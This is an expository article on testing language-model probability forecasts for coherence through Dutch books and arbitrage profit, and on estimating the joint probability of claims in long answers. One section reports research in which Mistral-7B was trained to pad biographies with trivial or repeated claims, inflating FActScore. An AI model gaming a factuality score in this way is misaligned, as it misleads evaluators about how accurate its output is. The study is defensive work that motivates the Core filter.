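A model can pass every test on two claims at a time and still be incoherent. Suppose a host invites Anna, Ben and Carla, who all dislike one another, to dinner. A model gives a probability of 0.5 to each guest coming and 0 to any two of them both coming. The numbers for Anna and Ben are coherent because they fit a distribution that gives 0.5 to Anna coming without Ben and 0.5 to Ben coming without Anna. The same is true of the other two pairs.

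No distribution produces all six numbers. For each pair, the model assigns a probability of 0 to both people coming, and its numbers also imply a probability of 0 that both stay away, so exactly one of the two must come. If Anna comes, Ben and Carla must both stay away, and if she stays away, they must both come. Either case contradicts the requirement that exactly one of Ben and Carla comes.

A trader can turn this into a guaranteed gain. The trader sells the model a one-dollar ticket on each guest for 50 cents, which brings in $1.50. To cover the cases where two or three guests come, the trader also takes a one-dollar ticket on each pair from the model, at the model's price of zero.

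| Guests who come | Trader pays on single guests | Trader receives on pairs | Trader's gain, including the 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |

The trader gains at least 50 cents on six one-dollar tickets, or about 0.083 per dollar staked. The trader needs all six tickets to guarantee a gain, because any five of the six probabilities are coherent, and a tester who checked only groups of five would miss the problem. For example, without the 0 for Ben and Carla, the other five probabilities are consistent with a 50% chance that Anna comes alone and a 50% chance that Ben and Carla come together without her.

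Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, describes a more realistic case. A doctor hypothesizes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and each gene is present in 60% of patients. The figures for any two of the genes are consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that every patient has at least one of the two. But all three figures together contradict it, because the hypothesis implies an average of at least 2 of these genes per patient, and the figures give an average of only 1.8.

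### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that the probabilities assigned to a finite set of claims are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. So if a model's probabilities for a set of claims are jointly inconsistent, a Dutch book exists against them, even if the probabilities for every smaller group of those claims are coherent.

Half of the proof is short. If some distribution produces the probabilities, every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero under that distribution. Every combination of bets then also has an average gain of zero, so it can't have a positive gain in every outcome.

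The other half is easier to see with a picture. Each atom is a point with one coordinate per claim, which is 1 if the claim is true in that atom and 0 if it is false. Coherent probabilities are weighted averages of these points, and together they fill a solid shape with flat sides. Incoherent probabilities lie outside the shape, beyond at least one of its sides, and that side determines what the trader should bet on each claim. In the dinner example, the side is

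$$P(A) + P(B) + P(C) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ and } C) - P(B \text{ and } C) \le 1.$$

This holds in every atom, whether zero, one, two or three guests come, so it holds for every weighted average of atoms. Under the model's probabilities, the left side equals 1.5. The trader sells the claims with a plus sign and buys those with a minus sign.

### The best possible book

Andrews and Sarkar use the theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. They put the claims and atoms in a matrix *M*, with a row for each claim and a column for each atom. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 1 if claim *i* is true in atom *j*, and 0 otherwise. For the dinner, the matrix has six rows and eight columns:

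| Who comes | Model's probability | Nobody | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna and Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anna and Carla | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben and Carla | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

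Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for claim *i*, and $b_i$ the trader's stake on it, which is negative when the trader bets against the claim. The *arbitrage profit* is the largest gain the trader can guarantee with a total stake of 1:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

To compute it, one looks for the stakes and the largest number *t* that satisfy

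$$\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i) \ge t \;\text{ for every atom } j, \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

Writing each stake as a purchase minus a sale removes the absolute values and makes this a *linear program*, which standard software can solve. For the dinner, the solution is to sell a sixth of a ticket on each guest and buy a sixth of a ticket on each pair, for a profit of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The arbitrage profit also tells us how far the probabilities are from being coherent. It equals the largest change to any single probability when we move to the coherent set that makes this largest change as small as possible:

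$$\ell(p) = \min_{q \text{ coherent}} \; \max_i \, |q_i - p_i|.$$

In the dinner example, lowering each guest from 0.5 to 0.417 and raising each pair from 0 to 0.083 makes the probabilities coherent. They then match the distribution in which each guest comes alone with probability 1/4 and each pair comes without the third guest with probability 1/12. Every probability moves by 0.083, which equals the arbitrage profit.

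To see why the two are equal, suppose some coherent probabilities differ from the model's by at most ε. Under the distribution behind them, a bet gains at most ε on average per unit staked, so no book can guarantee more than ε. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games with opposed interests, supplies the converse: some book always reaches this limit. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof and credits the result to earlier work on measuring incoherence. (Other measures of distance can lead to different corrected probabilities.)

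Andrews and Sarkar give an example in which a model estimated where a stock's next daily return would fall. It gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two ranges don't overlap and together make up the third, so the third probability should be 0.7833. A trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range. The payouts always cancel, which leaves a profit of

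$$\frac{0.8167 - (0.4000 + 0.3833)}{3} \approx 0.011.$$

Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 would make them coherent.

The model probably counted the returns in each range to get these three numbers and miscounted at least once. The prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, and the numbers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places. The first two counts add up to 47, not 49.

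The profit is smaller than the mismatch because the trader has to spread the stake over three claims. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation missed a sum of 1 by the same 0.0334, the profit would be 0.017. A low arbitrage profit can therefore occur alongside a larger error in a sum that involves many claims.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 pairs of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. They measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Each claim places the return in one of these ranges or in a combination of them, which gives 14 claims that are neither certain nor impossible. The models received the stock's previous returns but not the company's name, and answered each question in a separate session.

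GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can explain only about 0.00005, since the models gave probabilities to four decimal places. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199. On a typical stock-day, at least one of its probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make its answers coherent.

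The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, than in arbitrage profit, which varied by a factor of almost 100. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because incoherent probabilities are always further from the truth than some coherent ones. Some of the models were also trained on data from after the forecast dates. Memorized outcomes would make a model both more accurate and more coherent, which would strengthen the correlation, but Brier scores near 0.2 suggest little memorization.

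The measure doesn't require outcomes, so the researchers could also ask about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead. Average profits were between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the next-day figure for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Linked events

The next experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar asked it about two stocks on the same day, first with 14 claims about each stock and then with 16 more about both, such as "both returns will be below −1". Adding the joint claims raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024.

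This comparison is biased towards finding more incoherence in the larger set, because the trader can ignore any added claims, so adding them never lowers the arbitrage profit. The researchers therefore also compared sets of eight claims, four about single returns and four about combinations of returns. In the *linked* sets, the probabilities of some combinations had to add up to the probability of one of the single-return claims. For example, the probability that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B is in each of its four ranges. In the *dispersed* sets, the combinations belonged to different single-return claims, which allowed a wider range of coherent answers.

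The average profit was 0.00097 higher for linked sets with two stocks and 0.0021 higher for linked sets with two days. This supports the conclusion that richer logical relations expose more incoherence. It doesn't show that the model reasons worse about linked events, because linked sets impose an extra equation that the same errors in individual answers can break.

### Irrelevant remarks, averaging and shared prompts

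A coherent forecaster could change its probabilities after reading an irrelevant remark, but the new probabilities should still be consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes to the prompt, and most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. A note that the user had drunk coffee that morning had a significant effect. Some notes increased incoherence about tenfold, and the largest increases came from a note that expressed optimism about the stock and one in which the user had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

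The 70% remark could do this by acting as an anchor. If it pulls the answers for both a claim and its negation towards 0.7, they will add up to more than 1. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also caused a significant increase, which is hard to explain by treating the remark as evidence about the stock.

Relevant information had mixed effects. Giving the model the correct number of past returns in each range lowered incoherence, as one would expect if miscounting caused some of the errors. Telling the model to count the returns itself and then adjust the result using its judgment greatly increased incoherence, as did giving it the company's name and a news headline. The model may count differently or make inconsistent adjustments in separate sessions.

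Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only a little, because it removes only errors that vary between runs, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five. Averaging can't raise the arbitrage profit above the average profit of the separate sets of answers.

When one prompt contained all 14 claims, incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about the size of rounding error. Putting a claim and its negation in one prompt also reduced incoherence, but putting two less closely related claims together increased it. The 14 claims have only four atoms, so a model given all of them can assign a probability to each atom and add these to get the probability of each claim. Sets with many more atoms might be harder to reconcile.

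These prompt experiments cover one model and one kind of forecast. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether different prompts would change the order of the 15 models.

### Separate chats and internal probabilities

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) studied more varied forecasts and also found that models were much more consistent within one chat. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios, using questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The scenarios were ten claims with their negations, ten pairs of paraphrases, and ten series of six thresholds, in which probabilities should never rise as the threshold gets harder to reach.

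In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every model and type of test. For example, Gemini gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. In a single chat, where each model could see its earlier answers, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply basic probability rules but lack a shared set of probabilities that persists between chats.

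The researchers counted every violation because a trader could profit from even a small one by multiplying the stakes. The high rates in separate chats therefore don't measure how serious the incoherence was. A pair that adds up to 1.05 counts as much as one that adds up to 1.23, and Gemini produced both. Random variation can easily create small violations, especially in a series of six thresholds, which has 15 pairs to compare.

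At least one of the paraphrase tests is also unfair, because it treats courts blocking restrictions on mail-in ballots as the same event as courts striking them down. A court can temporarily block a rule without striking it down, so Qwen was coherent in giving 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down. Gemini and Gemma gave striking down the higher probability, which is harder to defend.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested probabilities that probes read from 12 models' activations. The probes gave each statement a probability of being true, false or neither, since some statements were about invented cities, drugs and words. For each pair of statements *P* and *x*, the probes also estimated these three probabilities for "Given *x*, *P*". The paper then checked whether one joint distribution over the nine combinations of truth values for *P* and *x*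 could produce all nine estimates.

For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs passed the test exactly. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because the test often leaves almost no room for error. In the logic the researchers use, "Given *x*, *P*" has the same truth value as *P* unless *x* is false. They chose only statements *x* that the model did not appear to consider false. When the probability that *x* is false is close to 0, the estimates for *P* and "Given *x*, *P*" must be nearly identical to pass.

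Making the estimates coherent required changing the median model's probabilities by 0.015 for statements about city locations, 0.052 for medical uses of drugs, and 0.062 for word definitions. These are root-mean-square averages over nine probabilities, so 0.062 could mean that one probability changed by 0.19 and the other eight stayed the same.

A model's statements may be far from coherent as a whole even if each pair needs only a small correction, because pairs are corrected separately and may require different probabilities for the same statement. In the dinner example, no pair needs correction, but the full set needs a change of 0.083.

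Errors can also be low on average but large in particular groups of claims. Dragonevskiy measured arbitrage profit on small sets of related claims in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median profit was at most 0.024 when all the questions had the same format. Comparing answers to a Russian yes-or-no question with answers to its English true-or-false version gave an average profit of 0.15 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 0.064 for the largest.

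For the largest model, the median profit from negations and paraphrases was 0 on capital cities but 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. The maximum for a pair of claims is 0.5, which a model reaches, for example, if it is certain of both a claim and its negation. The largest model was close to certain in most of its answers, so its low overall median is weak evidence of careful probability estimates.

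### Why checking everything is hard

The linear program for the dinner has eight atoms, because each of three guests may or may not come. A set of *n* claims has up to 2ⁿ atoms. Twenty claims can have about a million, and fifty can have about 10¹⁵, which is too many to write down a program with a column for each.

A coherent set of probabilities always has a short proof of its coherence. Finger describes a result that any *k* coherent probabilities can be produced by a distribution with positive weight on at most *k* + 1 atoms. For fifty probabilities, 51 atoms are enough. Finding the right atoms is hard, but anyone who knows which ones to use can check the sums quickly.

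Deciding whether probabilities are coherent is, in general, *NP-complete*. This means that proposed solutions are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. One special case is deciding whether a list of logical statements can all be true, which is the same as deciding whether they can all have probability 1. Finger cites a proof that the problem stays NP-complete even for some types of statements whose logical consistency is easy to decide, so adding probabilities can make an easy logical problem hard.

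Testing small groups of claims takes much less computation than testing the full set. Dragonevskiy notes that for any fixed group size, the number of groups grows only as a power of *n*. A hundred claims have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Larger groups can reveal larger profits, but only testing the full set is guaranteed to find the largest one.

*A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that, unless every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution, no manageable list of extra rules can make pairwise checks complete in general. Specifically, no list of linear rules that grows only as a power of the number of claims, *n*, can then guarantee that the probabilities for all pairs come from one distribution. The same is true for groups of three, or of any other fixed size above one.

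### Adding atoms only when they matter

*Column generation* avoids writing down the whole matrix. It starts with a few atoms and adds others only when they could change the result. For arbitrage profit, it works as follows:

1. Choose a short list of atoms.
2. Find the trader's best book against the atoms on the list.
3. Search all the other atoms for one in which this book gains less than it guarantees on the list.
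4. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 2. If there isn't, the book is the best possible.

For the dinner, suppose the list starts with the atoms in which nobody comes or one guest comes alone. The trader's best book is to sell a third of a ticket on each guest, which guarantees a gain of 0.167 across the listed atoms. But the trader would lose 0.5 if all three guests came, so the method adds that atom. In the next book, the trader sells 0.2 of a ticket on each guest and buys 0.133 of a ticket on each pair. This gains at least 0.1 in the five listed atoms and 0.033 in each of the other three. Since the trader gains in all eight atoms, the probabilities are incoherent, and the method has proved it after listing only five. To find the exact profit of 0.083, it has to add atoms in which two guests come.

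Finger describes a version that decides whether probabilities are coherent. It finds each new atom with a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements true. The search can still take impractically long in the worst case, but it never requires storing all 2ⁿ atoms. *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) applies the same approach to a restricted language for describing categories and their relationships.

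### Sets with a simple structure

Many practical sets have far fewer than 2ⁿ atoms. The six claims about Donbass have only seven, because each threshold implies all the lower ones. To test a series like this completely, it is enough to check that the probabilities never rise from one threshold to the next. Mutually exclusive claims also have at most *n* + 1 atoms. Even in the four-day version of the stock experiment, the returns have only 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations of ranges, so the full linear program is small.

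A large set may also split into groups with no logical connection to each other. These groups can be tested separately because, if each is coherent, multiplying their distributions gives a distribution for the whole set. The overall arbitrage profit is then the largest profit in any group. A hundred claims in twenty unrelated groups of five need at most 32 atoms per group, or 640 in total, instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

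Pairwise tests are enough to establish coherence when the tested pairs don't form a loop. Suppose the model gives probabilities for Anna and Ben together and for Ben and Carla together, but not for Anna and Carla. We can then build a joint distribution over all three by starting with Anna, adding Ben using the first pair, and adding Carla using the second. The dinner example can pass every pairwise test and still be incoherent because its third pair closes the loop.

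When a full test takes too much computation, partial work can still give lower and upper bounds on the total incoherence. A book against some of the claims is also a book against the whole set, so its guaranteed profit is a lower bound. For any coherent set of probabilities, the largest difference from the model's answers is an upper bound. If the best book found so far guarantees a profit of 0.04, and some coherent set of probabilities is within 0.05 of the model's answer on every claim, then the total incoherence, measured as arbitrage profit, is between 0.04 and 0.05.

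All of these methods depend on a correct list of the logically possible atoms. Andrews and Sarkar knew their list because they built the claims from ranges of returns, but for claims in ordinary text, a person or another model has to judge which combinations are possible. If a tester wrongly treats blocking a rule and striking it down as the same event, Qwen's coherent answers of 0.70 and 0.60 appear to allow a guaranteed profit of 0.05, but the trader would lose money if a court blocked the rule without striking it down.

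## Estimating the joint probability of a large set of dependent claims

A model's probabilities for separate claims can be coherent and still allow a wide range of joint probabilities. Narrowing the range requires working out how the claims depend on each other. In a long text, many claims repeat or imply one another.

Suppose a model writes a short history of a town that contains these five claims:

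| | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The council closed the harbour bridge in March 2019. | 0.9 |
| A′ | In March 2019, the council shut the bridge over the harbour. | 0.9 |
| B | The harbour bridge closed at some point in 2019. | 0.95 |
| C | The ferry ran extra crossings in spring 2019. | 0.75 alone, 0.8 given A |
| D | The town museum opened in 1931. | 0.7 |

A′ is a paraphrase of A, A entails B, and D is independent of the rest. A reader can estimate the joint probability in five steps:

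1. Split the text into claims.
2. Merge paraphrases.
3. Drop any claim that another claim entails.
4. Group the remaining claims by what they depend on.
5. Compute the joint probability of each group and multiply the results.

The next table starts from the product of all five marginals and shows the effect of each correction.

| Correction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.7 | 0.404 |
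| Merge A and A′ | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.7 | 0.449 |
| Drop B | 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.7 | 0.473 |
| Use the probability of C given A | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.504 |

### Where each step goes wrong

Researchers usually split text by instructing a language model to rewrite each sentence as short, self-contained claims. The model can lose the links between these claims. For example, it might split "The council closed the bridge because an inspector found a crack" into "the council closed the bridge" and "an inspector found a crack", with no claim that one caused the other. The joint probability of the parts is then higher than the probability of the original sentence. The model can also add claims that the text doesn't make. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by checking that the source passage entails each claim.

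Making claims self-contained creates repetition. If the model replaces "it reopened in May" with "the harbour bridge, which the council closed in March 2019, reopened in May", the new claim includes the claim that the council closed the bridge in March 2019. *DnDScore* (2024) found that a duplicate filter removed more of the claims rewritten in this way than of the originals.

To merge paraphrases, one can run an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, in both directions on each pair of claims. Twenty claims have 190 pairs, so this takes 380 checks. Clustering the claims by meaning first reduces the number of checks. A program converts each claim into a list of numbers, groups claims with similar numbers, and checks entailment only within each cluster. But similar claims can still conflict. "The museum opened in 1931" and "the museum opened in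 1932" might well share a cluster, and merging them would give a positive joint probability to claims that can't both be true. Clusters can also drift, as when "in March" joins "in spring" and "in spring" joins "in the first half of the year". Checking every claim in a cluster against every other prevents this drift.

Dropping entailed claims requires checking entailment in only one direction, but the stronger claim has to stay. Dropping A and keeping B would lose the month the bridge closed and who closed it. Pairwise checks also miss any claim that follows only from several others together. Small errors matter less here, because the estimate is too high by at most the sum of each dropped claim's probability of being false while all the kept claims are true.

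Claims can be grouped by asking the model conditional questions, such as "Suppose the council closed the bridge in March 2019. How likely is it that the ferry ran extra crossings that spring?" If the answer differs from the marginal probability of the ferry claim, the two claims belong together. Noise can hide this difference. Moving from 0.75 to 0.8 is a change of 0.29 in log-odds, and in Potash's study, rewording alone shifted the gap between direct and decomposed answers by 0.16 to 0.64, depending on the model. That gap combines several answers, so a single answer may vary less, but asking once would probably not be enough to detect the link between the bridge and the ferry. Even weak links are worth finding, since a correlation of 0.27 nearly doubled the joint probability of the ten claims from a shared source.

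### Seven ways to compute the joint

The table gives the number of questions that each method needs for *n* claims and for a list of twenty.

| Method | Questions for *n* claims | For 20 claims | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence product | *n* | 20 | Ignores all dependence |
| Chain rule | *n* for each order | 20 | Errors multiply, and the order affects the result |
| Average over a hidden fact with two states | 2*n* + 1 | 41 | The claims share more than one hidden cause |
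| Bayesian network, at most two direct causes per claim | up to 4*n* − 5 | 75 | Missing or wrong arrows |
| Maximum entropy from pairs | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 210 | Misses dependence among three or more claims |
| Complete scenarios | one for each scenario | about 100 | Scenarios are not representative, and small probabilities need many of them |
| Direct question | 1 | 1 | Nothing shows how the model reached its answer |

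The independence product is a reasonable choice only after the first four steps, and then only between groups.

The chain rule, with a conditional question for each claim after the first, handles repetition automatically because A′ and B both have probability 1 given A. Merging A′ with A and dropping B first still saves two questions and removes the chance that the model answers 0.97 instead of 1.

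If the probabilities are coherent, the order of the claims doesn't change the result. Starting with C instead of A gives 0.75 × 0.96 × 0.7 = 0.504, because the probability of A given C is 0.72/0.75 = 0.96. But a model that fails to account for extra ferries being evidence of a closed bridge might still give A a probability of 0.9, which lowers the joint estimate to 0.473. Trying several orders shows how much such mistakes affect the estimate. Twenty claims have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, too many to try. Putting causes before effects probably makes the questions easier to answer.

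Long lists create another problem for the chain rule. To estimate the last of twenty claims, the model must assume the other nineteen are true, and it may overlook some of them. Random errors in the estimates partly cancel, but a consistent bias compounds. If each of the nineteen conditional probabilities is 3% too high, the joint probability is about 75% too high.

Averaging over a latent variable suits claims with a shared source, but the estimate depends heavily on the probability that the source is reliable. In the earlier example of ten claims from one source, lowering that probability from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the joint probability from 0.655 to 0.574. The method also assumes that nothing else connects the claims. If the source copied five of them from a single unreliable document, those five would tend to be false together even if the source was otherwise reliable.

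### Networks, maximum entropy and scenarios

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with an arrow from each claim to the claims that directly depend on it. The model estimates the probability of each claim for every combination of truth values of the claims it directly depends on. In the town history, the only arrow runs from A to C, so the model must estimate the probability of C both when A is true (0.8) and when A is false (0.3). The joint probability that all the claims are true uses only the first number, but the second can be used to check the estimates, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 should equal the marginal probability of C, 0.75.

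If every cause is on the list, the joint is a single product. Hidden causes require a sum. Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023), in *SMProbLog*, explain the calculation with a standard example about a house alarm. A burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, and the neighbour being at home 0.5, all independently. Either a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and the neighbour calls if the alarm sounds while she is at home. These three facts can combine in eight ways. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which she calls gives

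$$0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14.$$

The alarm sounds with probability 0.28, and the neighbour calls with probability 0.14. Since the neighbour calls only if the alarm sounds, the joint probability of "the alarm sounded" and "the neighbour called" is also 0.14. Multiplying the marginals would give 0.039.

The number of combinations doubles with each independent fact, so software first rewrites the rules into a form that makes the sum fast to compute, although this form can itself be very large.

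A language model may also draw the wrong diagram. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark which steps of a mathematical solution relied on which earlier ones. It did this well enough for short solutions but had difficulty with long ones. Its diagrams for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops, because most facts about a person's life don't follow from each other in any particular order. These diagrams show which claims justify others, which is slightly different from what a Bayesian network needs, but a Bayesian network can't contain loops either.

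The maximum-entropy method needs no diagram. The user asks for the probability of every claim and every pair. Many distributions usually match these answers, and the method picks the one with the largest *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of atom *j*. This is the most evenly spread distribution that the answers allow, so it adds no dependence beyond what they require. For A, C and D, it gives the correct 0.504. It fails when dependence doesn't show up in pairs. In the example of two fair coins and the claim that they match, every pair looks independent, so the method gives 1/8 for all three claims instead of 1/4.

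The method also has no solution if the pairwise answers are incoherent, as with the three dinner guests. One then has to look for a distribution as close as possible to the answers. In *Let's Think Var-by-Var* (2024), a language model proposes relevant variables and numerical constraints on them, and an optimiser reconciles the constraints. The resulting distributions were coherent, but on questions from three real datasets they were about as close to the data as the model's direct answers.

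Another approach is to have the model write many complete scenarios, each of which settles whether each claim is true, and use the fraction in which all the claims are true as the estimate. Estimates made this way are always coherent because they come from one set of scenarios. They are accurate only if the model writes each kind of scenario as often as the probability it assigns to that kind implies. A model that tends to write typical or tidy stories will produce too many in which the claims fit together.

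Small probabilities are also hard to estimate this way. With 100 scenarios and a joint probability near 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. If the joint probability is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 scenarios makes every claim true, which would make the estimate 0.

Asking directly for the joint probability takes one question and isn't necessarily less accurate. Potash found that answers assembled from parts were closer to the truth than direct answers in fewer than half of his cases. But a direct answer doesn't show whether the model multiplied probabilities, used the probability of the least likely claim or guessed. The Fréchet bounds detect only large errors. For A, C and D they allow anything from 0.35 to 0.70, so the mistaken 0.404 would pass. One conditional question gives the probability of A and C together, 0.72, which raises the lower bound to 0.72 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.42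 and rules out 0.404.

### How repetition inflates factuality scores

Researchers who evaluate long answers usually report the share of claims that a reference work supports. FActScore, a common measure, splits a biography into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The share of true claims can be high even when the probability that all of them are true is low. Suppose an answer makes five independent claims, each with a probability of 0.5. On average half are true, and the joint probability is about 0.03. If the answer adds ten paraphrases of a claim that is certain to be true, such as "she was a person", the expected share of true claims rises to 83% while the joint probability stays the same.

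Jiang and colleagues showed that a model can exploit this. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated claims. They then scored the biographies with and without Core, a filter that selects which claims to count.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

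Without the filter, both kinds of empty biography scored much higher than the ordinary ones. In another test, the researchers put errors into accurate biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted text scored higher than the original.

Core chooses a subset of the claims in which none entails another. Let $x_i$ be 1 if claim *i* stays and 0 if it goes, and let $w_i$ be its weight. The filter looks for the choice that maximises

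$$\sum_i w_i x_i, \quad \text{with } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever one of claims } i \text{ and } j \text{ entails the other.}$$

A second condition limits the share of claims that the source text doesn't support. Each claim's weight is the negative logarithm of its probability given obvious background facts, such as that the subject of a biography exists. Trivial claims therefore get a weight close to 0.

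The weights matter when Core is used to filter claims before computing their joint probability. With equal weights, Core might reduce a set of claims about the astronaut Michael Collins to "Michael Collins was a pilot", because that counts as much as any other single claim in the chain. The joint probability calculation should instead keep the claim that he was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969, because it entails the others. Weighting by informativeness favours that claim.

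However, Core doesn't always keep the strongest claim. If a compound claim and its two parts are all on the list, Core keeps the compound only when its probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities. When the parts make each other more likely, the compound's probability is higher than that product, so Core keeps the parts separately. The joint probability of the parts is the same as the compound's probability, but the reader has to estimate the dependence between them.

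Core depends on an entailment model, but the choice of model made little difference. Scores for individual biographies under three different entailment models had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. The filter can also lower scores for ordinary text. On medical answers, which the researchers scored with a different measure, it lowered the score from 83.4% to 71.3% for normal answers and from 87.3% to 1.8% for repetitive ones.

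Duplicates affect the score less when nobody is trying to inflate it. *DnDScore* applied Core to claims from several methods of splitting text and found that FActScore changed by less than two percent in all but one case, where it fell by almost four percent. Duplicates can still distort an estimate of joint probability. If ten of thirty claims at 0.95 are duplicates, removing them leaves the average at 0.95 but raises the joint probability calculated under independence from 0.21 to 0.36.

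### Limiting the chance that any claim is false

Instead of estimating the joint probability of an answer, one can delete doubtful claims until the rest are likely to be true together. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a way to do this in 2024 using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into a guarantee about new cases. It works as follows:

1. Collect *n* answers to questions like those the system will face, and split them into claims.
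2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the share of alternative answers that also contain it.
3. Have people mark which claims are true.
4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true.
5. Sort these *n* thresholds and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
6. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold.

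Suppose there are nine answers, with thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the acceptable error rate is 0.2. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the system keeps claims that score above 0.70. A new answer has a threshold of its own, which nobody knows. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, that threshold is equally likely to be the lowest of the ten, the second lowest, and so on. It is among the lowest eight with probability 0.8, and in those cases every claim that the system keeps is true. In general,

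$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{all retained claims are true}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit also requires that no two thresholds are equal.

This method's guarantee holds however strongly the claims in an answer depend on each other, because the method counts each answer once, according to whether any retained claim is false. It does assume that a person can judge each claim without looking at the rest. Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe the method as assuming that claims are independent, which is easy to misread as requiring statistical independence.

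The guarantee is also an average over answers, so it doesn't give the joint probability for any single answer. An 80% rate might combine easy questions where the retained claims are always all true with hard ones where they are all true only 60% of the time.

### Conformal methods for dependent steps

A true step in a mathematical solution can make no sense without the steps before it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example in which the original method deletes one of two equations for the slope of a line but keeps the next step, which sets "these" equal. They therefore require every retained step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the retained steps before it.

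Their version uses GPT-4o's diagram of which steps rely on which. For each threshold, it removes the steps whose risk scores exceed it, then any step that relies on a removed one. Calibration works as before, except that people judge whether the remaining steps form a valid argument. One variant moves each step's risk score towards the median score of the steps that rely on it, so a risky step gets a lower score if the steps that rely on it have low scores.

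On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the method reached 90% validity while keeping close to 80% of the steps, and 85% validity while keeping nearly 90%. The original method fell short of its targets by this stricter standard. The lower limit of the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of GPT-4o's diagrams if people judge the calibration answers correctly, but bad diagrams can make the method delete more than necessary.

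An output with no errors can still lack a correct final answer. At a target of 90%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained one, the same share as with the original method. But the filtered solutions were useful for a second attempt. The model's error rate was 28% at first. When the researchers asked it to complete a filtered solution, the rate fell to 10–14% with the new method and 17–26% with the original one.

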